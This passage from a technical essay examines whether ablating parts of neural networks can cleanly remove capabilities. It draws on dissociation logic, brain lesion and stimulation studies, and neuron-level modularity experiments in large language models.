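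For someone who wants a capability gone, opposition is fairly harmless, because the ablation still shows the net effect. A true backup is a bigger problem. P3 in the toy system of colours and shapes was a backup of this kind, silent until P1 stopped. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in every measurement of single parts in the intact model. Their remedy is to remove the known parts S first, then measure how much more damage each remaining part u causes when removed:

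score(u) = effect of removing u after S − effect of removing u from the intact model.

In the name task, this score ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage didn't reveal the backups, so the score depends on the experimenter already knowing which heads to remove.

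It might be possible to find couplings in advance, since Ahmad and colleagues found that the strength of a coupling correlated with how well the weights of the two components lined up. But Gong and colleagues, who studied some of the same heads, disagree with them about whether the compensating heads are dormant or already active. An engineer can act without settling this by removing the compensating parts too and measuring again.

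### A part that cuts across functions

With numbers, the earlier two-unit example shows how an ablation of the wrong part would mislead. Call the two signals a and b, and scale the activations so that the neurons carry

h = ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2).

Later layers recover a as (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b as (h₁ − h₂)/√2. With a = 3 and b = 1, the neurons' activations are h₁ = 4/√2 and h₂ = 2/√2.

Zeroing the first neuron leaves (0, 2/√2). This changes the readout for a from 3 to 1 and the readout for b from 1 to −1, so the experimenter would probably conclude that the functions are inseparable. But removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 instead separates them. The activity along that direction equals a, which is 3, and subtracting it leaves (1/√2, −1/√2). The readout for a is then 0, and the readout for b is still 1.

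Mean ablation can mislead in the opposite way. If a and b both average 2 across inputs, the first neuron averages 4/√2, which is also its value in this example, so replacing it with its average changes nothing, although both readouts use it.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) explains that a standard intervention replaces a whole variable, so it can't isolate a quantity spread over overlapping neurons. The paper describes methods that translate the activity into new variables, intervene on one of them, and translate back. In the example, the new variables are a and b.

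*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which writing new values into a subspace changed behaviour by activating a normally dormant pathway. Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers dispute this interpretation. Whichever interpretation is right, a change in behaviour alone doesn't prove that the subspace normally carries the function.

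### Neurons, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues turned the search for the right part into a test with three levels. At the first level, each function must have its own set of neurons. The second level allows any rotation of the activation space, which would solve the example above. But a rotation preserves angles, so it cannot fully separate two functions whose directions are not at right angles. If the angle between them is 45 degrees, deleting everything along one direction also shrinks the other signal by about 30%. The third level therefore allows linear maps that stretch and skew the space, with a limit on how much more they may stretch one direction than another. The levels are nested, since reordering neurons is a special case of rotation and rotation is a special case of a linear map.

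For each pair of tasks, the researchers searched for a map that divides the network's activity into a block for task 1, a block for task 2 and a remainder. They favored maps that let a simple readout perform each task from that task's block. They then ran the network on new trials. At every time step, they set one block to zero, mapped the result back to the neurons and let the network continue.

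Their index of double dissociation is

DDI = max(0, smaller on-target drop − larger off-target drop),

where each drop is a loss of accuracy. The on-target drops are the losses on the tasks that the two ablations were meant to impair, and the off-target drops are the losses on the tasks they were meant to spare. One set of ten networks had to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Intact accuracy averaged 87.2% on both tasks. Removing the motion block cut motion accuracy by 36.4 points and colour accuracy by 3.6. Removing the colour block cut colour accuracy by 31.4 points and motion accuracy by 2.6. The index for these averages is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. That is higher than it sounds, because a network that guesses between two answers still gets 50% right, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37.

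| Level | Softplus, two unrelated tasks | Tanh, two unrelated tasks | Tanh, motion and colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 | Near 0 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 | Near 0 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Saha and colleagues used the motion and colour networks to test whether a flexible map could produce a dissociation in any network. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. The method also scored low, as it should, on pairs of tasks that share a computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them. The best third-level score for such pairs was 0.05 in softplus networks and practically zero in tanh networks. Whether two functions can be separated therefore depends on the particular functions and the particular network. A dangerous capability that shares most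 of its computation with a useful one may have no separate subspace to remove.

Removing the remainder from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so each task also depended on activity outside its own block.

Saha and colleagues' abstract also describes the vision and language model results as dissociations under ablation, but those experiments only measured nearest-neighbour retrieval. In one vision model, neighbours with the same style were 16 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace, and neighbours with the same content were 5 times as common in the content subspace. These results are good evidence of how the models arrange information, but they don't show what removing a subspace would do.

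In their own motion and colour networks, a standard regression found a single direction that accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength. Removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network didn't need the direction to do the task, even though motion strength was easy to read from it.

### Does a double dissociation prove that there are two modules?

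A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate modules. If damage impairs task A and spares task B, task A may just be harder, and any damage might affect it first. A second injury that impairs B and spares A rules out that explanation, but it does not by itself show that A and B have separate modules.

In *Double Dissociation without Modularity* (1995), the psychologist David Plaut showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. He damaged an artificial network that read words aloud by way of their meanings. One pathway led from spelling to meaning, and a set of "clean-up" units turned a rough pattern of meaning into an exact one. Concrete words, such as "bed", and abstract words both used the pathway and the clean-up units, and neither kind had a part of its own. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they gained more from clean-up and came to depend on it. Damage to the pathway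 mostly harmed abstract words, because clean-up could correct the errors for many of the concrete ones. Severe damage to the clean-up units mostly harmed concrete words. Plaut also found that random lesions of equal severity could have different effects, so a single striking case is a poor guide.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made a similar point using a system whose workings are fully known. They simulated a chip with about 3,500 transistors running three video games, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether each game still started. Nearly half of the removals had no effect, and about as many stopped all three games. Some stopped only one, so the results contained double dissociations between games. But the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, so a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey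 Kong isn't specialized for that game, and we learn little about what a transistor does from which game fails.

Defenders of the method have good replies. The psychologist Max Coltheart and the philosopher Martin Davies argued in 2003 that data never logically entail a theory in any field. They treated separate modules as one possible explanation of a double dissociation, to be weighed against others. John Bullinaria and Nick Chater damaged networks of various sizes in the 1990s and concluded that double dissociations in networks without modules were largely an artefact of small scale. A defender could also argue that Plaut's lesions uncovered a real division of labour, between the first pathway and clean-up, and that only the labels "abstract" and "concrete" were wrong.

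The microprocessor result is also partly due to the tasks used. Jonas and Kording accept that their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip perform one operation at a time. Likewise, He and colleagues argue that causal studies of circuits need a careful breakdown of the behaviour. Playing a game involves many operations, as does "deception" or "writing code", so an ablation that affects one of these may have disrupted an operation that other abilities also use.

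Given these replies, a double dissociation is still evidence that the experimenter's two tasks correspond to two modules in the system, but it isn't proof. Bullinaria and Chater's result for large networks is encouraging for language models, although Saha and colleagues' results with overlapping tasks show that the choice of tasks matters at least as much as network size.

### What an ablation needs in order to work

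Whether a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong may not matter to an engineer who only wants to stop that game and keep the other two. Removing the right transistor achieves this, even though the transistor isn't specific to Donkey Kong. The removal would cause a problem only if someone loaded a fourth game that needed the same operation.

An ablation therefore requires causal separability, but only for the tasks and inputs on which people will use the damaged network. It doesn't require clustered wiring or specialised neurons, since the part removed can be a subspace. It also doesn't require encapsulation, as long as the functions worth keeping survive.

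The tests seldom cover all of those uses. Removing P1 and its backup P3 would stop the toy system from naming colours in photographs. P1 and P2 swap roles for drawings, so the same ablation would leave colour naming in drawings intact and might destroy shape naming instead. Tests on photographs also would not show whether further training could restore the lost ability, which matters a great deal for unlearning.

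## What do brain lesions and silencing show about separate functions?

Ngo's case for module pruning relied partly on brain injuries, which can take away one ability and leave others. Injuries are better evidence for pruning than brain scans, because they show what happens when a part stops working. But pruning requires the loss to be complete and lasting as well as selective, and the brain evidence for completeness and permanence is much weaker.

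### Recording a region and disturbing it

Most claims that a brain region handles some task come from recordings. A person looks at faces, houses and cars, and researchers look for places where activity is higher for faces. Finding such a place establishes functional specialisation. To learn whether a region contributes to seeing faces, researchers need to see what happens when it is disturbed. They can study people with lesions, which are areas of damaged tissue, or stimulate the region with an electric current. In animals they can also silence neurons with drugs or light.

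Recordings can show that a brain area responds to faces even when stimulating it doesn't change how faces look. Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014), in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*, tested ten people with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted on the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. Five had electrodes on the right and five on the left. Recordings showed that 13 electrodes on the right and 12 on the left were face-selective. The researchers then passed a current between neighbouring electrodes while the patient looked at someone in the room. All five patients with electrodes on the right saw the face change, and one said, "You just turned into somebody else". None of the five with electrodes on the left reported any change in a face, although four saw other things, such as sparkles or moving lights.

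Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, stimulated 52 sites in the same part of the brain in a new group of patients. Stimulation distorted how patients saw faces at 6 of the 24 sites that responded selectively to faces (25%) and at 3 of the 28 that did not (11%). This difference may be due to chance, since nine effects scattered at random over the 52 sites would put six or more on face-selective ones about 16% of the time. Position predicted the effects better than selectivity did, as all nine effective sites were among the 31 towards the back of the gyrus. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that at the three non-selective sites the current spread to face-selective neighbours. They call the stimulation results anecdotal because the results rely on patients' own reports at the bedside. Sites where stimulation had no effect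 may still contribute to seeing faces, since the current might have been too weak to disturb them.

Distorting a function is also different from removing it. The patient who saw the experimenter turn into somebody else had already taken part in a study by Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), *Electrical stimulation of human fusiform face-selective regions distorts face perception*. Stimulating two face-selective regions changed how faces looked but not how objects looked, so the effect was selective. But it did not significantly impair the patient's ability to name famous faces in pictures.

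The most striking selectivity comes from a single patient. Schalk, Kapeller and colleagues (2017), in *Facephenes and rainbows*, stimulated the fusiform face area, the best-known face-selective region, while the patient looked at objects. The patient saw illusory faces, but the objects otherwise looked the same. Stimulating nearby sites that preferred colour made the patient see rainbows. *Facephenes and rainbows* concludes that some regions serve only one specific mental process. It also warns against assuming that any information researchers can decode from a brain matters for behaviour. The other stimulation studies seem to support the warning well, but the claim about exclusivity goes further than the experiment. The illusory faces show that activity in the region is enough to produce the experience of a face, but not that a person without the region would stop seeing faces, which is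 what someone planning an ablation needs to know.

### Faces and objects

Lesions test that directly, and the clearest case for faces is a man known as CK. *What is special about face recognition* (Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann, 1997) describes how a road accident in 1988 left him unable to recognise most objects by sight and badly impaired his reading. His eyesight was sharp, and he could copy drawings of things he couldn't identify. He mistook a pen in a marble holder for a trophy, and he could no longer tell apart the toy soldiers he had collected since childhood. Yet he recognised faces in photographs, caricatures and cartoons as well as healthy people did, and he learned new faces normally.

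| Test | CK | Average of healthy controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cartoon faces, upright (out of 31) | 30 | 28 |
| Cartoon faces, upside down (out of 31) | 5 | 27 |
| Famous faces in disguise (two sets) | 85% and 68% | 69% and 66% |
| Famous faces, upside down (two sets) | 42% and 14% | 66% and 71% |

People with prosopagnosia can't recognise faces, but some of them can still tell one pair of glasses, one car or one sheep from another. CK had the reverse problem. Because he could still recognise faces, his case rules out the explanation that faces are just harder to tell apart than objects. The prosopagnosia cases rule out the opposite explanation, that faces are easier because people get so much practice with them. Together they form a double dissociation, which is evidence for two modules but not proof, as Plaut's reading network showed.

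CK performed normally with faces only when they were upright and the eyes, nose and mouth were in their usual arrangement, so the abilities he kept and lost don't divide simply into faces and objects. Moscovitch and colleagues infer that people normally use two systems to recognise faces. One processes an upright face as a whole. The other works from parts, and it handles both objects and any face that the first system can't process. CK had lost the second system, so he lost the ability to recognise upside-down faces as well as objects.

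An engineer who had deliberately caused CK's injury to remove object recognition, and had then checked for side effects with ordinary photographs of faces, would have found none. Removing face recognition instead would run into the same overlap, because the object system can handle part of face recognition. Moscovitch and colleagues cite evidence that people with prosopagnosia recognise upside-down faces no worse than upright ones, and sometimes better.

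CK's case also gives little guidance on where to cut, because scans of his brain showed no damage except a hint of thinning on both sides, towards the back. Other patients help locate the area, since prosopagnosia usually follows damage around the fusiform gyrus on both sides or only on the right. That agrees with the stimulation results, in which nearly all the distortions of faces came from stimulating the right side.

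### Language and reasoning

Evidence from people with aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, suggests that reasoning can survive when language is lost. This counts against the view of some philosophers and psychologists that language is the foundation of complex thought. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large lesions in the left hemisphere and severe problems with grammar. All three could still do calculations, including ones with brackets, whose structure resembles that of nested clauses in a sentence.

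In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence* (2018), Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues looked for the same separation in 80 people with long-standing brain lesions. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The multiple-demand system is a set of frontal and parietal regions (at the front and towards the top of the brain) that become active in many kinds of difficult task. Some of these regions lie right beside language regions, and their exact positions vary from person to person, so a scan of a lesion can't show directly which system the lesion has damaged.

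Woolgar and colleagues dealt with this by using probabilities. They scanned 63 healthy people doing a spatial memory task, to map the multiple-demand network, and 220 healthy people reading sentences or lists of made-up words, to map the language network. For each small volume of brain v, the map gives the share p of people in whom that volume was active. The damage to a network is then

D = Σ ℓᵥ pᵥ,

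where ℓᵥ is 1 if the lesion includes v and 0 if it doesn't. A lesion in a place where most people have language regions therefore counts heavily towards language damage. To estimate how much intelligence each patient had lost, the researchers predicted an earlier score from the patient's age and a reading test of premorbid IQ, and subtracted it from the current score. They then correlated these changes, and the patients' scores for verbal fluency, with D for each network. In the fluency test, patients had a minute to produce as many words as they could that begin with a given letter.

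| Correlation with | Damage to multiple-demand network | Damage to language network |
|---|---|---|
| Change in fluid intelligence | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Verbal fluency, adjusted for intelligence | 0.17 | −0.28 |

A negative number means more damage went with worse performance. Damage to the multiple-demand network predicted a loss of intelligence but not of fluency, while damage to the language network predicted a loss of fluency but not of intelligence. Multiple-demand damage also predicted a loss of intelligence among the 44 patients with frontal lesions, where the two networks are hardest to tell apart.

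This is good evidence that the two networks contribute differently, but the separation is less clean than it looks in the table. A correlation of −0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients, so most of the variation had other causes. The fluency scores were also adjusted. They originally correlated with intelligence at 0.41, and the researchers removed the part that intelligence could predict. That makes sense for studying what the language network does, but an engineer would care about unadjusted performance on a language test, which damage to reasoning could well lower. Woolgar and colleagues also excluded anyone with overt aphasia, so their group contains few of the people who had lost the most language. The aphasia cases partly make up for this.

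*Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* reports a larger study of 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Only patients with frontal lesions were impaired on a standard reasoning test, and those with damage on the right did worst. Most people depend mainly on the left hemisphere for language, so the worse results after right-sided damage also suggest that reasoning and language are separate. The finding that only frontal lesions impaired reasoning fits less well with a reasoning network that extends into the parietal lobes. Researchers agree more that the two functions are separate than they do about exactly which tissue is responsible for reasoning.

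### Functions that survive damage

Degeneracy, which made P3 troublesome in the toy system of colours and shapes, can also mislead studies of brain damage. Cathy Price and Karl Friston explained in 2002 that if either of two brain systems is enough for a task, only someone who has lost both will show a deficit.

In the toy system, P3 was a spare copy with no other function, but a backup in the brain may also have a function of its own. *From Action to Cognition* (Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois, 2021) describes degeneracy, following the biologist Gerald Edelman, as the ability of areas with different structures to carry out similar functions under some conditions and different functions under others. Removing such a backup as well would abolish the unwanted function, but would probably damage something else.

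Slow-growing tumours show how far a function can move. Frisch (2014), in *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological*, reviews reports of patients with tumours several centimetres across who had no obvious loss of ability before a seizure led to the tumour's discovery. Even basic functions such as movement can shift as the tumour grows, and may then largely survive its removal. A stroke that destroyed the same tissue within hours would usually cause plain deficits. So the effect of losing brain tissue depends on how quickly it is lost as well as where it is.

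Recovery from sudden damage can involve similar changes. In 2006, Dorothee Saur and colleagues scanned 14 people with aphasia three times during the year after a stroke in the left hemisphere. In the first days, the remaining language areas on the left responded only weakly. About two weeks after the stroke, language had improved and activity had risen on both sides, most of all in a region on the right that mirrors a major language area on the left. By the last scan, peak activity had moved back to the left and language had improved further. It is hard to tell from these scans whether the right side helped restore language or only became more active while the left recovered. Either way, a test in the first week would have overstated the permanent loss.

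Some recoveries replace one way of doing a task with another. Frisch retells the case of a soldier who had lost the main visual area in one hemisphere, and with it half of his field of view. Vision is normally sharpest at the centre of the field, which was now at the edge of what he could see. The lost half did not return, but without deliberate training he developed a new point of sharpest vision inside the remaining half, which gave him a usable centre again. The position of this point changed with what he was looking at.

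An artificial network with fixed weights can't reorganise like this. But Ngo proposes retraining the network after pruning, which would allow it to reorganise.

### Effects far from the damage

A lesion can also affect regions it did not damage. In 2012 Caterina Gratton and colleagues measured how activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together at rest in patients with focal lesions. Damage to regions that link different groups of areas reduced modularity (in the connectivity sense) across the brain, including in the undamaged hemisphere, but damage to regions with many links inside their own group did not.

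Not every lesion has such wide effects. *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions* found that stroke patients' networks were about as modular overall as those of healthy people. Deleting the damaged regions from healthy people's networks in a computer simulation also left overall modularity about the same, although simulated lesions at deliberately chosen locations did change it. The strokes were mostly in the area supplied by one artery, and the paper compares them to random attacks, which modular networks withstand well. This result doesn't rule out distant effects, because a network's overall modularity can stay similar despite serious local disruption.

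Electrical stimulation also affects regions far from the electrode. In *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation*, researchers stimulated four face-selective regions in one patient while recording from others. Face-selective activity fell in distant regions in both hemispheres, both in front of and behind the stimulated site. So when current at one site changed how a face looked in the earlier experiments, part of the cause may have been its indirect effect on other regions.

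Sudden silencing can make a region look necessary for a skill when it isn't. In 2015 Timothy Otchy and colleagues temporarily inactivated the motor cortex in rats and a region called Nif in songbirds, which severely disrupted the rats' learned movements and the birds' songs. But both skills recover on their own after the same regions are permanently destroyed. In the birds, the researchers traced the difference to a region that controls song and gets part of its input from Nif. Silencing Nif made activity in that region abnormal. After a permanent lesion, its activity and the song returned to normal within days.

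The songbird's control region could produce the song without Nif, but the abrupt loss of input disrupted it at first. Ablation can cause similarly unnatural activity in language models. The slower test is therefore more reliable for learning what a part does. The first day's result could mislead someone trying to disable a skill, because the skill may recover.

### Two hemispheres that hold the same memory

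*Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest example of a removal failing because the brain's organisation is modular. The researchers trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, remember it for 1.7 seconds, and then lick left or right for water. During the wait, the researchers could predict the lick from neural activity in a frontal region of either hemisphere alone.

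Silencing both sides with light early in the wait eliminated the activity that distinguished left from right on both sides. When only one side was silenced, the mice still chose correctly 77.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% on normal trials. Guessing would give 50%, so silencing one side reduced their advantage over chance by only about a fifth. An experimenter who silenced each side separately might conclude that neither matters much to the memory.

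Chen and colleagues defined a hemisphere's modularity as the fraction of its choice signal that remained while the other hemisphere was silenced. This measures how causally independent each hemisphere is of the other, and it varied widely between mice. In some mice each hemisphere kept its signal, while in others silencing the left hemisphere also abolished the signal in the right. Memory recovered best in mice whose hemispheres were both modular. In mice whose left hemisphere drove the right, silencing the left damaged the memory, and the signal had not returned by the end of the wait.

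The explanation is that the influence of one side on the other depends on the state of the side that receives it. The researchers modelled this as

x(t + 1) = αx(t) + βy(t),

where x is the choice signal in one hemisphere, y is the signal in the other, and α and β say how strongly each carries forward to the next moment. The model allowed β to take one value when x was strong and another when x was weak, and the data from undisturbed trials gave a smaller β when x was strong. Now suppose the experimenter silences the left side. The right side has a strong signal, so little of the disturbance gets through to it. The left side has lost its signal, so when the silencing ends its β is large and it takes the choice back from the right. The same connection is nearly closed while it could spread the damage and open when it can repair it.

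Independence between modules that do different jobs lets an engineer remove one and leave the other working. But two modules can also do the same job, and then independence protects the second copy from whatever happens to the first. Silencing the left side alone harmed the memory far more in the mice whose right side depended on it. A measure of modularity doesn't distinguish between independent modules that do different jobs and those that do the same one.

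This experiment used brief silencing, so it doesn't show how mice would manage after permanently losing one side. The roles of the hemispheres also weren't fixed. When the researchers trained other mice with the pole on the left instead of the right, the right hemisphere tended to drive the left. The left side of this region is therefore not the one to remove in every mouse.

Chen and colleagues also trained artificial recurrent networks with two modules on the same task. Some of these networks withstood silencing, although their training had not included it, and had developed the same kind of gating. This happened only when the connections between modules started out weak and stayed fixed, training changed only the connections inside each module, and the units were nonlinear. Other networks learned the task without becoming robust to silencing. The result shows that artificial networks can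 acquire protected copies without anyone designing the gating, but it gives no reason to expect such copies in every trained network.

### How much separability survives

The same selective losses recur in different patients, which is a strong argument for localised functions. If brain tissue were as interchangeable as the evidence for recovery might suggest, lesions should mostly make people worse at everything. Steeves, a vision researcher, cites four reports of people who lost face recognition with little or no trouble recognising other things, and three of the reverse. Degeneracy explains why some lesions have no effect, but not why others take away face recognition and spare object recognition.

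A later analysis of some of Karl Lashley's data also supports localisation. Lashley concluded from experiments on rats in the first half of the twentieth century that the amount of cortex removed mattered more than its location. But Ptak and colleagues report that the later analysis found that damage to the parietal cortex impaired the rats in mazes regardless of the size of the damage. They add that the main achievement of lesion studies was to identify the components of mental abilities, often without much interest in where those components were. On that view, distant effects and shifting locations do little to weaken the conclusion that the components exist.

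Compensation also has limits. Several years after his accident, CK still could not recognise objects normally. In some settings he could work out what an object was, for example that the yellow thing beside a sheet of lined paper was probably a pencil. In an unfamiliar cafeteria he could not do this, and all the food looked like coloured blobs.

Frisch objects that the localisers explain away untidy cases, and that hardly any lesion abolishes one function and leaves everything else untouched. The second point seems right for most patients, including CK, who had also lost much of his reading and part of his visual field. Researchers tend to write up the patients with the most selective deficits, so the published cases probably make brains look more separable than they are. Woolgar and colleagues' results are less open to this criticism because they didn't choose patients for a striking pattern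 of deficits, and they found selective effects that were real but modest.

The localisers' reply therefore holds for selective impairment, which is a real form of causal separability. Damage can make a person much worse at one broad function than at another, sometimes for years. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that removing a part eliminates a function completely and permanently while leaving the rest intact. Even when a deficit is severe, some of the ability may survive by another route, and a backup or later reorganisation may restore more of it.

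Causal tests also cover very few functions. In people, they depend on unplanned injuries and on electrodes that surgeons placed for medical reasons, so most of the evidence concerns abilities that clinicians already test, such as recognising things, speaking, remembering and moving. None of the experiments described here tests deception or the pursuit of long-term goals, the traits that Ngo hoped to prune.

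## Do language models have the separate functions found in brains?

Brain damage can take away much of a person's language while sparing their reasoning. If large language models divide these abilities in a similar way, evidence from brains is a better guide to the models than their different wiring suggests. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, by Pengrui Han, Jacob Andreas, Evelina Fedorenko and Andrea Gregor de Varda, is the most direct test, and it concludes that models develop the brain's modular organisation. The results clearly show that different kinds of task rely on different neurons. But disabling those neurons removed only part of each ability, and other studies that looked for different kinds of parts found less separation.

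### Finding the neurons behind 46 tasks

Han and colleagues chose 46 tasks from four domains and matched each domain to a network in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), which in people relies on the multiple-demand system. Nine test physical reasoning, such as predicting whether an object will float, and nine test social reasoning, such as inferring how someone feels after losing a competition. The researchers ran the tasks on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

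Every problem comes in two versions that differ in one detail and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" needs "are", while "The key on the table" needs "is". One could find the neurons that carry this difference by going through them one at a time, replacing each neuron's activation in the first version with its activation in the second, and measuring how much the model's preference for "are" weakens. But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million neurons in their feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately, so each problem would take over a million runs.

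Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. Each neuron gets the score

score = (z₁ − z₂) × g,

where z₁ and z₂ are its activations in the two versions. The gradient g is the rate at which the preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and g is 0.2, the score is 0.4, so replacing the activation should weaken the preference for "are" by about 0.4. A neuron that responds differently to "key" and "keys" but has no influence on the verb has a gradient near zero and gets a low score.

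The method can miss neurons that matter because it assumes that effects are linear and scores each neuron in an otherwise intact network. A dormant backup like P3 in the toy system has the same activation in both versions, so its score is zero. Han and colleagues also scored only feed-forward neurons, and only at the last token before the answer, so the scores leave out attention heads and anything neurons compute at earlier tokens.

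### How many neurons the tasks share

For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and all six models showed the same pattern. When a clustering program grouped the tasks by overlap alone, its groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

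If two lists of n neurons have k in common, their overlap is k/(2n − k), so an overlap of 12.9% means that about 23% of each list is shared, and 3.0% means about 6%. Even two tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons, which doesn't look like a single physical-reasoning module that all nine physical tasks use. But two random lists would share only about 0.1% of their neurons, so tasks in different domains share far more than they would by chance. This may be partly because the important neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers.

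Tasks in the same domain also resemble each other in wording, which could produce overlap without shared reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this by clustering the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Even with the best of four similarity measures, the clusters matched the domains with a score of only 0.39. Domain still predicted overlap after they adjusted for each measure, although the effect was much smaller when they adjusted for the best measure of sentence meaning than for the others.

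They also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. It answered both versions of a problem correctly 77% of the time in language, but only 3% in formal reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 9% in social reasoning. Guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse than that on reasoning because it tended to give both versions the same answer. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

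Han and colleagues infer that the finer divisions appear only in a model that can solve the tasks. The comparison shows that the datasets alone don't produce the pattern. It is weaker evidence that the pattern reflects reasoning, because a method for finding neurons that switch the answer will find little in a model whose answer doesn't switch.

The choice of tasks may also exaggerate how unified each domain is. Five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural, so neurons that track grammatical number could account for much of the overlap. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) also suggests this. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question.

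The match with brains is also partly an assumption, because it depends on the researchers' expectations about brains. Han and colleagues assigned tasks to brain networks according to what each network generally does. This is a reasonable way to form hypotheses, but they note that researchers have not tested many of these tasks directly against human brain activity.

### How much ability survived ablation

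To test whether the neurons mattered, the researchers took the top 0.1% for one task and disabled them during a different task, replacing each neuron's activation with the one it would have had in the other version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

Formal reasoning dominates the first average because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting each domain equally lowers the average to about 19 points. For social reasoning, the same-domain drop was only 7.9 points, which was not significantly different from the cross-domain effect.

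| Domain | Intact accuracy | Accuracy after same-domain ablation | Share of advantage over chance lost | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 84% | about 64% | 35% | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 85% | about 53% | 53% | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 81% | about 65% | 29% | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 83% | about 75% | 14% | 2.0 points |

The second and third columns come from subtracting the reported drops from the average accuracies, with chance at 25%. The researchers looked for important neurons using only problems the intact model had answered correctly. If they used the same problems for the ablations, the models started with higher accuracy and kept more of the ability than the table shows.

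Accuracy in all four domains stayed well above chance, even though each replacement activation came from a problem with a different answer and pushed the model towards that answer. If the selected neurons had carried the whole difference between the two versions, the model would have been wrong almost every time.

This kind of replacement can also hide damage to other domains. A neuron that is equally active in both versions keeps its activation, even if the model can't do the task without it. Setting neurons to zero avoids this problem, and Han and colleagues tried it in one model with 32 billion parameters.

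| Neurons chosen for | Same-domain drop, misleading activations | Same-domain drop, zeros | Other-domain drop, misleading activations | Other-domain drop, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

The results do show selectivity, since zeroing the neurons for one domain lowered scores in the others by less than a point on average. But scores within the targeted domain fell by at most 8.5 points, when falling to chance would have meant a drop of nearly 60. Mean ablation gave similar results. Most of each ability must therefore have come from other parts of the model, such as neurons below the cutoff or attention heads.

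Many of the task's own top neurons were probably still working, too. The researchers never tested a task with its own neurons disabled, because they were asking about domains and an effect there would have been trivial. That test would be one of the most useful measurements for an engineer who wants to remove an ability. The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if someone disabled every neuron that matters to any task in a domain.

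Disabling more neurons does more damage, but the damage is less selective. In the same model, with misleading activations and equal weight for each domain, disabling the top 0.05% of neurons lowered scores by 15.0 points within a domain and 1.2 elsewhere. Disabling the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 elsewhere, so the ratio fell from about 13 to 2.6. The few most important neurons are quite specific to their domain but carry only part of the ability, and disabling enough neurons to seriously damage it also harms other abilities.

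In a demonstration with the larger sets, the researchers asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. When they instead set the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons to zero, it wrote grammatical sentences but reached wrong conclusions. This is a double dissociation, but only on a single question.

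### Different contrasts find different language units

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) searched for language units in language models by comparing responses to real sentences and to lists of made-up words, the same kind of contrast Woolgar and colleagues used in people. From the residual stream after each layer, they picked the units that responded most strongly to sentences relative to made-up words.

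Disabling the top 1% of language units severely damaged language in all ten models tested. Prompted with "The quick brown fox", one model produced "of An O of An O of". Disabling the same number of randomly chosen units had little effect. Disabling even the top 0.125% of language units caused a clear loss on tests of grammar and language understanding.

The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. They expected disabling these units to harm performance most on hard mathematics problems, but found clear evidence of this in only three of ten models. For social reasoning, they compared stories about people with false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs, and found specialised units in four of ten models.

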